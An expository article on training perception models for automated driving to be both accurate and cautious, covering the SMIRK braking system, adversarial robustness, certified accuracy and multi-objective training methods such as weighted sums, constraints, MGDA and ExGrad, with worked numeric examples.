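# Training Safety-Critical Perception Models for Both Accuracy and Caution

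## The two objectives and what counts as caution

A perception model is a program that turns sensor data, such as a camera image or a lidar or radar scan, into statements about the surroundings, such as that a pedestrian stands 20 metres ahead. Most current ones are deep neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that engineers fit to labelled examples. Cars, drones and aircraft rely on these models to decide when to brake or steer, and a mistake can kill someone. The model should therefore be both accurate on ordinary inputs and cautious, meaning that when the input changes slightly it keeps the right answer, errs only in the less dangerous direction, or gives no answer. Training for caution usually lowers accuracy somewhat, so as a rule no single solution is best on both objectives.

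### A camera that feeds a brake

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a small and unusually well documented open-source emergency braking system for pedestrians. It runs in a driving simulator under easy conditions: rural roads, clear daylight, speeds of at most 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian. When the radar finds an object ahead, the software computes the time to collision. If that time is under four seconds, the newest camera image, 752 by 480 pixels, goes to a pedestrian detector. If the detector finds a pedestrian, another network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules screen out physically impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes at full power.

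For each object, the detector outputs a class, a box (centre, width and height in the image) and a confidence between 0 and 1. SMIRK treats the object as a pedestrian if the confidence is above 0.448, and gets its distance from the radar. Other detectors estimate distance themselves. *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) works with detectors that output a three-dimensional box, described by seven numbers: three for the centre, three for the size and one for the rotation.

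SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, so missed braking and unnecessary braking are both failures. Borg and colleagues rate a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but one the driver can still counteract by braking. Braking for a "ghost", when no pedestrian is there, is less severe but can also be fatal, and the driver can do almost nothing about it. They set a target for each error. The detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and produce at most one false detection per thousand images.

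US law makes the same two demands in *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations). The car must not hit a pedestrian mannequin in the prescribed tests. In a test with a harmless steel road plate, automatic braking must not add 0.25 g or more to what manual braking would produce. The rules apply to cars built from September 2029. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reported at the end of November that the regulator had proposed a delay to September 2031 because the technology "has not progressed as much as expected".

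Engineers usually train a detector by minimising an average:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label, $f_\theta$ is the network with parameters $\theta$, and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the label. Training lowers the average loss by gradient descent, which adjusts $\theta$ in many small steps.

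An average treats errors of equal size as equally bad, even when one is more dangerous. In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) at the car supplier Bosch give the example of a car at 30 km/h that fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. Common metrics count this the same as missing a pedestrian directly in front of the car. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compare two incorrect boxes for a truck that are off by the same distance and overlap it equally. Standard metrics score them the same, although one places the truck too far away and leaves part of its rear uncovered. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) makes the same criticism of ordinary regression losses, and *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) extends it from driving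 to medical decision support.

### Why a small change can flip the answer

A model with a good average can also fail suddenly on images very close to ones it gets right. Suppose a simplified detector computed its score for "pedestrian" as a weighted sum of the image's 360,960 pixel brightnesses, each between 0 and 1, with weights of either 0.001 or −0.001. Now suppose every pixel with a positive weight were darkened by 2/255, which is two steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale, and every pixel with a negative weight were brightened by the same amount. A person would hardly notice, but each change lowers the score, and together they lower it by 360,960 × 0.001 × 2/255, or about 2.8. With the usual logistic conversion from score to confidence, a confidence of 0.80 would drop to 0.19, far below SMIRK's threshold.

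Real networks, which are nonlinear, fail in much the same way. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) took photographs of cars that a strong network classified correctly and found slightly altered versions that it classified as a bird, a frog, an aeroplane and a horse. This happens partly because engineers fit the network to a finite set of images in a very high-dimensional space, which does little to constrain its output between those images. Willers and colleagues add that a network learns correlations between pixels and labels without understanding what a pedestrian is.

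To reason about this, one first has to say which changes the model must withstand. The commonest choice, used by Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, is a perturbation set of radius $\varepsilon$ around the image, often called an $\varepsilon$-ball:

$$B_\varepsilon(x)=\{\,x' : |x'_k-x_k|\le\varepsilon \ \text{for every pixel } k\,\}$$

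The worst-case loss is the highest loss anywhere in that set:

$$\max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)$$

Computing it exactly is NP-hard, which means in practice that the effort can explode as networks grow. So people work with bounds on either side. An attack searches the set for a harmful image $x_{\text{adv}}$, and the loss there can only be too low an estimate. A verifier, a program that tries to prove a property over the whole set, yields a number $L_{\text{ver}}$ that can only be too high:

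$$L\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{adv}}),y\big)\;\le\;\max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\;\le\;L_{\text{ver}}$$

The same squeeze applies when one counts right answers on a test set:

- Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images on which the model is right.
- Robust accuracy is the share on which it stays right under a specified attack.
- Certified accuracy is the share on which a verifier proves it right for every image in the set.

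In an invented example, a model classifies 940 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attack causes it to misclassify 300 of those, so its robust accuracy is 64%. A verifier proves that the model is robust on 560 of the remaining 640, so its certified accuracy is 56%. On the other 80 images, the attack fails and the verifier runs out of time, so the true worst-case accuracy is between 56% and 64%. Such undecided cases are common. Kaulen and colleagues note that hard properties often can't be decided with a reasonable amount of computation.

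### Two losses at once

The training problem can now take its full form. Write $C$ for a caution loss, which is zero when the designer would accept an answer as cautious and positive otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the data. The designer wants to solve

$$\min_\theta\;\Big(\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\,,\;\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)} C(f_\theta(x'),y)\big]\;\Big)$$

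The two objectives are the expected clean loss and the expected worst-case caution loss. Setting $C$ equal to $L$ gives the ordinary worst-case loss, but $C$ can differ from $L$. For example, a designer concerned only about overestimated distances can choose a $C$ that penalizes only those errors.

Minimising two losses together requires a rule for when one pair of losses is better than another. The usual rule is dominance. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both losses and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of models that no other model dominates. Four invented models illustrate these definitions.

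| Model | Clean loss | Worst-case caution loss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.90 | on the front |
| B | 0.18 | 0.45 | on the front |
| C | 0.25 | 0.50 | dominated by B |
| D | 0.40 | 0.30 | on the front |

B is better than C on both losses, so there is no reason to pick C. The table alone doesn't determine the choice among A, B and D. Moving from A to B lowers caution loss by 0.45 and raises clean loss by only 0.08. Moving from B to D lowers caution loss by 0.15 and raises clean loss by 0.22. Whether the move to D is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed pedestrian and a needless stop are, and those values have to come from outside the training problem.

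This front is drawn from only these four models, and a better training method might produce a fifth that dominates B. How far accuracy and caution conflict in principle is a separate theoretical question.

### What the designer can mean by caution

Under all the usual definitions of caution, the designer specifies a set of acceptable outputs, and the model's output must stay in that set for every $x'$ in $B_\varepsilon(x)$. The definitions differ in which outputs the set includes.

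The narrowest choice is stability, where the answer must not change at all:

$$f_\theta(x')=f_\theta(x)\quad\text{for all } x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)$$

Huang and colleagues define the safety of a classification decision as its stability within a region around the image. This definition applies to a single decision, whereas the older notion of risk averages over all images. The user specifies the region, and a human is assumed to put everything in it in the same class. Stability suits tasks in which no error is clearly the harmless one, such as classifying traffic signs. The German traffic sign benchmark that Huang and colleagues used has 43 classes, which have no natural order from dangerous to safe.

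For numeric outputs exact sameness is too strict. Cheng (2019), in *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving*, deals with networks that output quantities such as the position of the lane centre, and allows a tolerance $\Delta$ around the label:

$$|f_\theta(x')-y|\le\Delta$$

The tolerance allows for variation in the labels. When Cheng's team labelled the lane centre twice on the same 1,280-pixel-wide image, the two labels commonly differed by 10 pixels, so a model that misses the label by 8 pixels has arguably made no error. A symmetric tolerance fits here because errors to the left and right are about equally bad.

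Cheng measures the deviation from the label. Measuring it from the model's own unperturbed output gives something weaker, and for a distance $d$ the gap is easy to write down:

$$|f_\theta(x')-d|\;\le\;|f_\theta(x')-f_\theta(x)|\;+\;|f_\theta(x)-d|$$

The first term on the right is how far the perturbation moves the model's answer, and the second is how wrong the answer was before the perturbation. In *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, Wang, Huang and colleagues compute a bound on the first term and pass it to a safety check of the vehicle's controller. Their method assumes that the model is exactly right on unperturbed input, and they acknowledge that bounding its error on such input is generally very hard. A controller needs both terms, which is a reason to keep clean accuracy as a separate objective.

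Braking is different because one direction of error is usually less dangerous. Liao and colleagues, in their 2022 paper, require that the predicted box cover the whole object as seen from the car, and that it never be farther away than the object. For the distance $\hat d$ in the model's output this becomes a one-sided condition:

$$\hat d_\theta(x')\le d\quad\text{for all } x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)$$

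Liao and colleagues state their requirement for a single image, and the "for all" extends it to the whole perturbation set. The true box must lie inside the predicted one in the camera view, the predicted box's nearest corner must be no farther away than the true box's, and the front edges of the two boxes must not cross when seen from above. Covering the object in the image is not enough, because a very large box placed far behind the object would also cover it. They leave the object's class out of the requirement, reasoning that a car should avoid hitting anything, but this would not work for SMIRK, which must ignore traffic cones.

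Each choice of a "safe side" needs its own argument, because underestimating distance can also cause harm. It can trigger ghost braking. It can also cause errors in the software that tracks objects across frames, a problem Liao and colleagues mention but set aside. Suppose the model reads ten frames a second and places a car 2.0 metres too near in one frame and 1.5 metres too near in the next. Both estimates err on the safe side, but the 0.5-metre change in error makes the gap appear to close 5 metres per second more slowly than it does, and a planner that uses this speed may brake late.

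The one-sided idea also applies to classification when the labels are "safe" and "unsafe", where the model may call a safe thing unsafe but never the reverse. *Learning-based Adaptive Safety-Critical Control With Evolving Unsafe Regions* (2025) trained a classifier on 5,792 labelled positions to identify the unsafe parts of a workspace, with an adjustable penalty for calling an unsafe position safe. As the penalty rose, the classifier labelled more safe positions unsafe, and at 6.92 it no longer labelled any unsafe training sample safe.

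Abstention, finally, adds an extra output, written $\bot$, for "no answer":

$$f_\theta(x')\in\{y,\bot\}\quad\text{for all } x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)$$

It suits systems that have a fallback. The fallbacks Willers and colleagues list are giving more weight to a parallel sensor, starting an emergency manoeuvre, and handing over to the driver. They also warn that networks tend to be overconfident, and that common designs can assign arbitrarily high probabilities to inputs far from the training data, so a low confidence score is not a reliable trigger by itself. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) surveys monitors that check stability instead, accepting an input only if the output stays stable when the input or the network changes slightly. This requires running the network several times per image, which a car may not have time to do.

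Whether abstaining is cautious depends on what happens next. When SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images rejects an object, the system abstains by not braking. That is right if the object is a cone, but if it is a real pedestrian, not braking creates the hazard the system exists to prevent. One bad frame can be enough, because SMIRK permanently ignores an object once the check has rejected it. The driver is then the only fallback. The US standard requires a warning light if a dirty sensor degrades performance below the required level, so the driver at least knows when the whole system is impaired.

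### Perfect scores from useless models

Each objective on its own has solutions that nobody would want.

A model that gives the same output for every image meets the stability condition for any $\varepsilon$, and a verifier could prove this immediately. Such a model can also look accurate. Only 1.98% of the images in SMIRK's development data contain no pedestrian, so a model that always reports one would be right about whether a pedestrian is present in 98% of the images, but on the road it would brake for every object the radar flags.

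Liao and colleagues note that a detector could meet their requirement for safe-side errors by placing every box just in front of the car. The car would then never move, so their training loss keeps an accuracy term. A model that always abstains is likewise never wrong, but it is useless. *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts* (2024) describes how a sound method can unintentionally produce such a model: an error bound that must hold over the whole input domain may be so loose that it never permits a confident decision. Bounds that depend on the individual input allow decisions where the data are good. Even with these bounds, many test digits remained too uncertain to classify after training on 10,000 images of handwritten digits.

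The same thing happens outside perception. In *Safe Start*, Lam and Meesena (2026) study optimisation under rare catastrophes in general. They observe that a conservative enough decision can typically avoid the catastrophe almost entirely, but that such decisions are usually impractical.

Optimizing for clean accuracy alone fails in the opposite way, producing a model that is right on nearly every test image but wrong on slightly altered versions of most of them. Kaulen and colleagues avoided both extremes in their search, high clean accuracy with extremely low certified accuracy and the reverse, because they considered such models uninteresting.

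These models can still be on the Pareto front. If caution means stability, the constant model has a caution loss of zero, and only another perfectly stable model with better accuracy could dominate it. Comparing the output with the true label in the caution loss, instead of with the model's own earlier output, partly fixes this because a constant answer is then penalised wherever it is wrong. The clean loss, or an explicit limit on false alarms and refusals, still has to catch boxes on the bumper and permanent abstention.

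Comparing the output with the label also matters because a wrong answer can be stable. If a network classifies a pedestrian as a cone for every image in the perturbation set, the stability condition holds and a verifier will confirm it. Certified accuracy, as Kaulen and colleagues define it, therefore counts an image only if the network gives the correct label to every image in its perturbation set.

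### Which changes to guard against

A camera on a car meets several sorts of change, and the $\varepsilon$-ball describes some of them much better than others.

Sensor noise alters every pixel slightly and independently. It easily fits inside the ball but is far less harmful than the worst image there. In the weighted-sum detector above, a change of 2/255 per pixel in the most harmful directions moved the score by 2.8. When the directions are random, the contributions mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.005, some 600 times less. A model can therefore pass any amount of testing with random noise and still fail under a deliberate attack of the same size. Conversely, if noise is the only concern, requiring worst-case protection over the whole ball may reduce accuracy for no benefit.

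Changes in brightness and contrast affect all pixels together, roughly as $x'=ax+b$, where $b$ shifts the brightness and $a$ scales the contrast. A cloud that darkens the scene by 20/255 moves the image well outside a ball of radius $\varepsilon = 2/255$, although a driver would still recognize the pedestrian. Enlarging $\varepsilon$ to 20/255 would include this change, but also a vast number of speckled images that no camera produces. It makes more sense to define a separate perturbation set by giving a range for each of $a$ and $b$.

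$\varepsilon$ also has a sensible upper limit. If SMIRK's 45-degree angle of view is horizontal, a pedestrian at 80 metres is about 20 pixels tall and 6 wide. When the pedestrian's clothing differs from the road behind it by 8 brightness steps, a ball of radius 8/255 contains an image in which the pedestrian has vanished. No model can give both images the same class and be right on both, so Huang and colleagues' assumption that every image in the region should have the same class no longer holds.

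Geometric changes almost always fall outside the ball. Moving the picture sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel at a sharp edge white, which is the largest change possible. Small rotations, a slightly different camera angle and scratches on the lens behave the same way. Huang and colleagues handle these as "manipulations" that the user chooses for the application. Cheng instead perturbs the values at a later layer of the network, each by at most $\kappa$. If training brings the corresponding loss to zero, then any image whose features at that layer lie within $\kappa$ of those of some training image gets an output within the tolerance $\Delta$ of that training image's label. This guarantee can cover global changes such as a shift in lighting, but it is hard to tell which real images it covers.

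Deliberate attacks come in two forms. An attacker with access to the raw sensor data can add a faint pattern to the whole image, and the ball models this kind of attack. An attacker without access can put a printed patch on a wall or on the road. The patch covers few pixels but can change them by any amount, so it too falls outside the ball. Willers and colleagues consider patches more worrying for cars, because the attacker doesn't have to break into the vehicle and one patch works on all passing traffic. Wang and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a patch on the road led vehicles out of their lane.

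Not every project has to deal with attackers. Borg and colleagues followed SOTIF (ISO 21448), a standard that covers hazards arising when a system works as designed but not well enough, and that excludes attacks. Their robustness requirements state that the detector must find pedestrians whatever their upright pose, size or appearance, and do not mention $\varepsilon$. The legal test for emergency brakes also covers a limited range of conditions, with runs in daylight and darkness but none in rain or fog, and always with clean sensors.

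Some of the worst failures involve more than a small change to a known image. Willers and colleagues list training data that represent the real world badly, new vehicle models that appear after training, and rare dangerous situations that no test drive recorded. An image of that kind may be far from every image in the test set, in which case even a certified accuracy of 100% would not show how the model behaves on it, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$.

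## Combining accuracy and caution in one training problem

Gradient descent lowers a single number, but the training problem involves both the expected clean loss $L_1(\theta)$ and the expected worst-case caution loss $L_2(\theta)$. The designer needs a rule that combines them into one training procedure. The choice of rule matters because some rules can never produce certain models on the Pareto front, however long training runs.

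### Adding the losses

The commonest rule is the weighted sum:

$$\min_\theta\; w\,L_1(\theta)+(1-w)\,L_2(\theta),\qquad 0<w<1$$

At each step, the training program draws a small batch of images, computes the clean loss, estimates the worst-case loss with an attack or a provable bound, and moves $\theta$ slightly against the gradient of the sum.

If a model minimises this sum, no other model dominates it, because a dominating model would have a smaller sum. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, note a partial converse. When both losses are convex (bowl-shaped) functions of $\theta$, every point on the front minimises the sum for some choice of weights. The losses of a neural network are not convex, and then the weighted sum can miss models. Suppose training could produce only these three:

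| Model | Clean error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.30 |

All three are on the Pareto front. B has a smaller weighted sum than A only if $0.07\,w<0.12\,(1-w)$, which requires $w$ below 0.63. It has a smaller sum than C only if $0.18\,(1-w)<0.08\,w$, which requires $w$ above 0.69. No $w$ meets both conditions, so minimizing the weighted sum always selects A or C. On a chart of the two errors, B lies just above the straight line from A to C, and minimizing a weighted sum never selects a point above such a line.

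A system that ran A on a random 53% of images and C on the rest would average 0.12 and 0.46, slightly better than B. But the carmaker would then have two networks to verify, and the car's response to a given pedestrian would depend partly on chance.

The weights are also a poor measure of how much the designer cares about each loss, because they depend on the scale of the losses. Xin and colleagues trained networks on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, to label each pixel and estimate depth. The labelling loss was about ten times the depth loss, and most of the models that did best on the test images were trained with a labelling weight below 0.2.

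### Limiting one loss

Safety requirements usually come as limits, such as SMIRK's 7% of missed pedestrians. The designer can put a limit directly into the training problem:

$$\min_\theta\; L_2(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_1(\theta)\le c$$

In the example, requiring a clean error of at most 0.15 rules out C. Of the two models left, B has the lower worst-case error, so this rule selects B, which no weighted sum could do.

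The usual way to train under a limit is to attach a multiplier $\lambda$ to the limited loss and update it along with the network:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla\big(L_2(\theta)+\lambda L_1(\theta)\big),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\rho\,(L_1(\theta)-c)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ and $\rho$ are step sizes. While the clean loss is above the limit, $\lambda$ grows and accuracy gets more weight. Once the loss is below the limit, $\lambda$ shrinks. The designer no longer has to guess the weight, but for any fixed $\lambda$ the network still minimises a weighted sum, so training can again miss B. In the example, the minimiser is C when $\lambda$ is below 2 and A when it is above 2. Since C's clean loss is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises until the minimiser switches to A. A's clean loss is below the limit, so $\lambda$ then falls, and training can swing between the two without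 settling on B.

A common remedy is to add a penalty proportional to the square of the violation. With a penalty of $100\times\max(0,\,L_1-0.15)^2$ and $\lambda=0$, C scores 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.48, so B has the lowest score and is chosen. In practice, training has to limit a smooth loss instead of the error rate, because an error rate is a count and has no useful gradient. A network that meets the limit on its training images may exceed it on new ones, so the designer still has to check the error rate on images held back from training.

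Lam and Meesena add the probability of a rare catastrophe, multiplied by a weight, to the average loss. They use the link between limits and multipliers to estimate how large the weight should be. If the probability may be at most 0.001%, the corresponding weight is roughly one divided by that limit, or 100,000. A much smaller weight hardly affects the solution, and a much larger one makes it overly conservative.

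Strict priority is a more extreme rule. The designer ranks the losses, minimises the more important one to reach a value $m$, and then minimises the other while keeping the first at or below $m+\tau$. With $\tau=0$, the second loss only breaks ties, which are rare, so putting accuracy first gives A and putting caution first gives C. If caution means stability, putting it first with $\tau=0$ is even worse, because it leaves little besides constant models. Some slack makes the rule usable. With accuracy first and $\tau=0.10$, the rule again limits the accuracy loss to 0.15 and selects B.

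Zhao and Kronqvist (2024), in *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks*, apply limits to a network that is already accurate. Their method starts from 10 to 50 adversarial examples, which are slightly altered training images that the network gets wrong. It looks for the smallest change to the parameters $\hat\theta$ that corrects them all without raising the training loss:

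$$\min_\theta\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_y(\tilde x;\theta)\ge f_j(\tilde x;\theta)+\delta,\quad L_1(\theta)\le L_1(\hat\theta)$$

The first condition requires the score of the right class $y$ to exceed that of every wrong class $j$ by a small margin $\delta$ on every adversarial example $\tilde x$. Because both conditions are nonlinear, the algorithm replaces them with linear approximations, solves the easier problem, adds new approximations at the solution and repeats, up to 20 times. It collects candidate networks along the way, discards those that another candidate dominates, and picks one of the rest by a weighted sum.

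On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 50 examples raised a small network's accuracy under attack from 3.7% to 62.4%, while its clean accuracy stayed at 97.8%. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches the perturbation set in several small steps. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, the best accuracy under attack was 43.9%, up from 30.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 82.2%. When Zhao and Kronqvist instead added 50 examples to the ordinary training data, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack reached only 33.0%, and its clean accuracy fell by seven percentage points.

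The CIFAR-10 attack used only three steps, so a stronger one might well remove part of the gain. Computing time is the larger obstacle. Correcting a network of 174,970 parameters took 19 to 30 hours on a laptop, although Zhao and Kronqvist expect that parallel computing would shorten this a lot. They also prove that, if their problem has a solution, a finite set of adversarial examples can be enough to make a network robust on all the training images it classifies correctly. However, the set may be too large to compute with.

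### Minimising the larger loss

The weighted maximum, or Chebyshev rule, considers only whichever weighted loss is currently larger:

$$\min_\theta\;\max\big\{\,w_1\,(L_1(\theta)-z_1),\;\;w_2\,(L_2(\theta)-z_2)\,\big\}$$

The reference values $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the lowest losses the designer could hope for. With both at zero and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A scores 0.12, C scores 0.16 and B scores 0.096, so the rule selects B, which has the lowest score. The rule can reach any point on the front, whether or not the front is convex. To aim at a particular point, the designer makes each weight inversely proportional to that point's corresponding loss, measured from $z$. For B, the ratio of the first weight to the second is 0.48 to 0.12, or four to one.

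Equal weights would be a mistake here. The perturbation set includes the unaltered image, so the ordinary worst-case loss is never smaller than the clean loss. If the caution loss is this worst-case loss, then with equal weights and $z_1=z_2=0$ the maximum is always the worst-case loss, and the clean loss has no effect on training.

The maximum also has a kink where the two terms are equal. On either side of it the gradient comes from only one of the losses, so training can jump back and forth. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation:

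$$\mu\,\log\Big(e^{\,w_1(L_1-z_1)/\mu}+e^{\,w_2(L_2-z_2)/\mu}\Big)$$

Each step takes about as much compute as one with a weighted sum. The smoothing parameter $\mu$ has to be small, because the formula behaves like a weighted sum when $\mu$ is large. In the example, $\mu=0.01$ gives B a score of 0.103 and A a score of 0.120, so B is still preferred. At $\mu=0.05$, B scores 0.131 and A scores 0.129, so A is preferred.

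Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, tested an unweighted maximum of the losses from changes to pixel values, small local distortions, and rotations and shifts of the whole image. As they strengthened the pixel attack, its loss became the largest almost everywhere, and the network ended up much like one trained on that attack alone. They also show that, under some regularity conditions, a minimiser of the maximum is a stationary point of some weighted sum of the losses, where the sum's gradient is zero but the sum is not necessarily at its lowest.

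Their own method, Pareto adversarial training, keeps a weighted sum but recomputes the weights $\alpha_i$ at every batch. It has four losses, one for clean images and one for each kind of perturbation. The weights minimise the squared differences between the weighted losses, so that no single loss dominates:

$$\min_\alpha\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}\big[(\alpha_iL_i-\alpha_jL_j)^2\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i\alpha_i=1,\;\;\alpha_i\ge0,\;\;\sum_{i\ge1}\alpha_i\,\mathbb{E}[L_i]=r$$

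The designer sets $r$, and a larger $r$ shifts weight from the clean loss ($i=0$) to the three robust losses. When training on CIFAR-10 included a strong pixel attack, averaging the attack losses gave 56.4% clean accuracy and 66.0% mean robust accuracy over the three kinds of perturbation. Pareto adversarial training with $r=3.5$ gave 82.6% and 66.8%. With a milder attack, it beat averaging by only about one point of mean robust accuracy. The average, as Sun and colleagues define it, covers only the attack losses and gives the clean loss no weight of its own. A fixed sum with a sensible weight on the clean loss would have been a harder test of the large gain in clean accuracy.

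### Combining the two gradients at each step

Other methods look at the gradients themselves. Write $g_1$ and $g_2$ for the gradients of the two losses. *DeepMTL2R* (2026), which describes a software library for training ranking systems on several objectives, covers 21 algorithms and gives the form that most of their updates take:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,d,\qquad d=w_1g_1+w_2g_2,\qquad w_1+w_2=1,\;\;w_1,w_2\ge0$$

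A small step lowers loss $i$ by about $\eta\,g_i\cdot d$. The gradients conflict when $g_1\cdot g_2$ is negative, because stepping down either gradient raises the other loss.

Take $g_1=(2,0)$ and $g_2=(-1,1)$, whose product is −2. Equal weights give $d=(0.5,\,0.5)$. The first loss falls by $1.0\,\eta$, but $g_2\cdot d=0$, so to first order the second loss does not change. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) instead picks the weights that make $d$ as short as possible:

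$$w_1=\frac{(g_2-g_1)\cdot g_2}{\|g_1-g_2\|^2}=\frac{4}{10}=0.4,\qquad d=0.4\,g_1+0.6\,g_2=(0.2,\,0.6)$$

Now $g_1\cdot d=g_2\cdot d=0.4$, so both losses fall equally. (If the formula gives a weight outside the range from 0 to 1, the algorithm uses 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.) Balancing the two decreases reduces their total from $1.0\,\eta$ to $0.8\,\eta$. When the shortest combination has length zero, no small step can lower both losses, and the algorithm stops. It can stop at many points along the front, and the designer cannot choose which one.

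PCGrad removes the conflicting part of each gradient by projection. Removing the component of $g_1$ that points against $g_2$ leaves (1, 1), and removing the component of $g_2$ that points against $g_1$ leaves (0, 1). A step along their average, (0.5, 1), lowers the first loss by $1.0\,\eta$ and the second by $0.5\,\eta$. A weighted sum of $g_1$ and $g_2$, with weights of 0.43 and 0.57 and a longer step, gives the same update. For two losses, such methods therefore amount to weighted sums whose weights can change at every step.

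In *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that gradient conflict is the main reason weighted sums give a poor trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They measure conflict as $\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|\,(1-\cos\varphi)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the clean and adversarial gradients and $\varphi$ is the angle between them, and derive an upper bound that grows with the square of the radius $\varepsilon$. In a small test on telling handwritten ones from twos, the measured conflict grew almost quadratically with $\varepsilon$, and clean and adversarial accuracy both fell as the conflict grew.

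Their method sets a target $\gamma$ for the cosine of the angle between the update and the clean gradient. If the cosine between the clean and adversarial gradients is at most $\gamma$, the method adds just enough of the clean gradient to the adversarial one to reach the target. If this cosine is higher, it uses the clean gradient alone. The method therefore prioritizes clean accuracy. In the example, taking $g_1$ as the clean gradient and $\gamma=0.8$ gives the update (1.33, 1). This lowers the clean loss by $2.67\,\eta$ but raises the caution loss by $0.33\,\eta$, whereas MGDA would have lowered both.

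On CIFAR-10, Xue and colleagues report 86.6% clean accuracy and 74.4% robust accuracy under PGD, against 82.4% and 47.0% for equal weights. But under AutoAttack, a standard battery of stronger attacks, the same network's robust accuracy was only 35.2%, and with $\gamma=0.9$ it was 24.7%. A drop of 39 points between two attacks of the same radius suggests that the network had mostly become resistant to PGD rather than to attacks in general. To rule this out, Xue and colleagues also ran an attack that does not use gradients. However, an ordinary network with no defence kept 70.3% accuracy in that test, more than the 68.1% of the equally weighted one, so the attack was probably too weak to distinguish the two.

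Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ExGrad*, introduce a method that also allows negative weights. For each batch it computes three gradients: one on clean images, one on attacked images, and one on attacked images after a harmful shift in the network's own parameters. The third comes from an earlier training method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). ExGrad then takes a small trial step along each gradient and measures how the margin changes on the attacked images, where the margin is the lead of the right class over the best wrong one. It undoes each trial step and chooses weights $\beta$ that should improve the margins most, especially where they are small or negative:

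$$\beta_{\text{clean}}+\beta_{\text{adv}}+\beta_{\text{awp}}=1,\qquad \|\beta\|\le R$$

The designer sets $R$, which limits how far the weights can move from one third each. At $R=0.8$ the clean gradient had a negative weight in 58% of batches during the first pass through the data, and soon in nearly all batches. Training could still improve clean accuracy despite the negative weight, because the other two gradients usually point partly the same way as the clean one. Late in training, the update's component along the clean gradient was 0.73 times that gradient's length at $R=0.8$, and 0.15 times at $R=1.2$.

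The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for ExGrad, AWP, plain adversarial training, and TRADES, a widely used loss that adds a weighted robustness term to the clean loss.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.0% | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| TRADES, highest of three weights | 82.4% | 53.1% | 49.9% |
| AWP | 82.6% | 56.5% | 51.1% |
| ExGrad, $R=0.8$ | 83.8% | 56.5% | 51.3% |
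| ExGrad, $R=1.2$ | 79.8% | 59.2% | 50.0% |

Under AutoAttack, ExGrad's lead over AWP at $R=0.8$ is smaller than the spread between its three training runs. At $R=1.2$ the network does better under PGD and worse under AutoAttack, so part of the gain is specific to PGD-style attacks. The results on CIFAR-100 are clearer. At $R=0.8$, clean accuracy rose from 54.0% to 57.8% and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 25.8% to 27.5%. Ye and colleagues picked the best stage of each training run by its PGD accuracy on the test set, which inflates the figures for all the methods. ExGrad takes 45% longer than AWP per pass through the data.

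In one of their control runs, fixed weights kept about three quarters of the adaptive weights' gain over AWP. Accuracy under PGD was 56.5% with AWP, 58.4% with $\beta$ fixed at (−0.33, 0.60, 0.73), and 59.0% with weights recomputed at each batch. The fixed values were the average of $\beta$ at the best stage of earlier runs with $R=1$, so finding them still required the adaptive runs.

### Whether a well-tuned weighted sum is enough

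A new method can easily beat a weighted sum with badly chosen settings. In 2022, two groups of researchers tested whether new methods still perform better when the weighted sum is tuned as carefully as they are.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, 2022) found that an unweighted sum of the task losses, with standard regularisation (common measures against overfitting), matched or beat more complex methods on popular benchmarks. They suggest that many of those methods work partly as regularisation.

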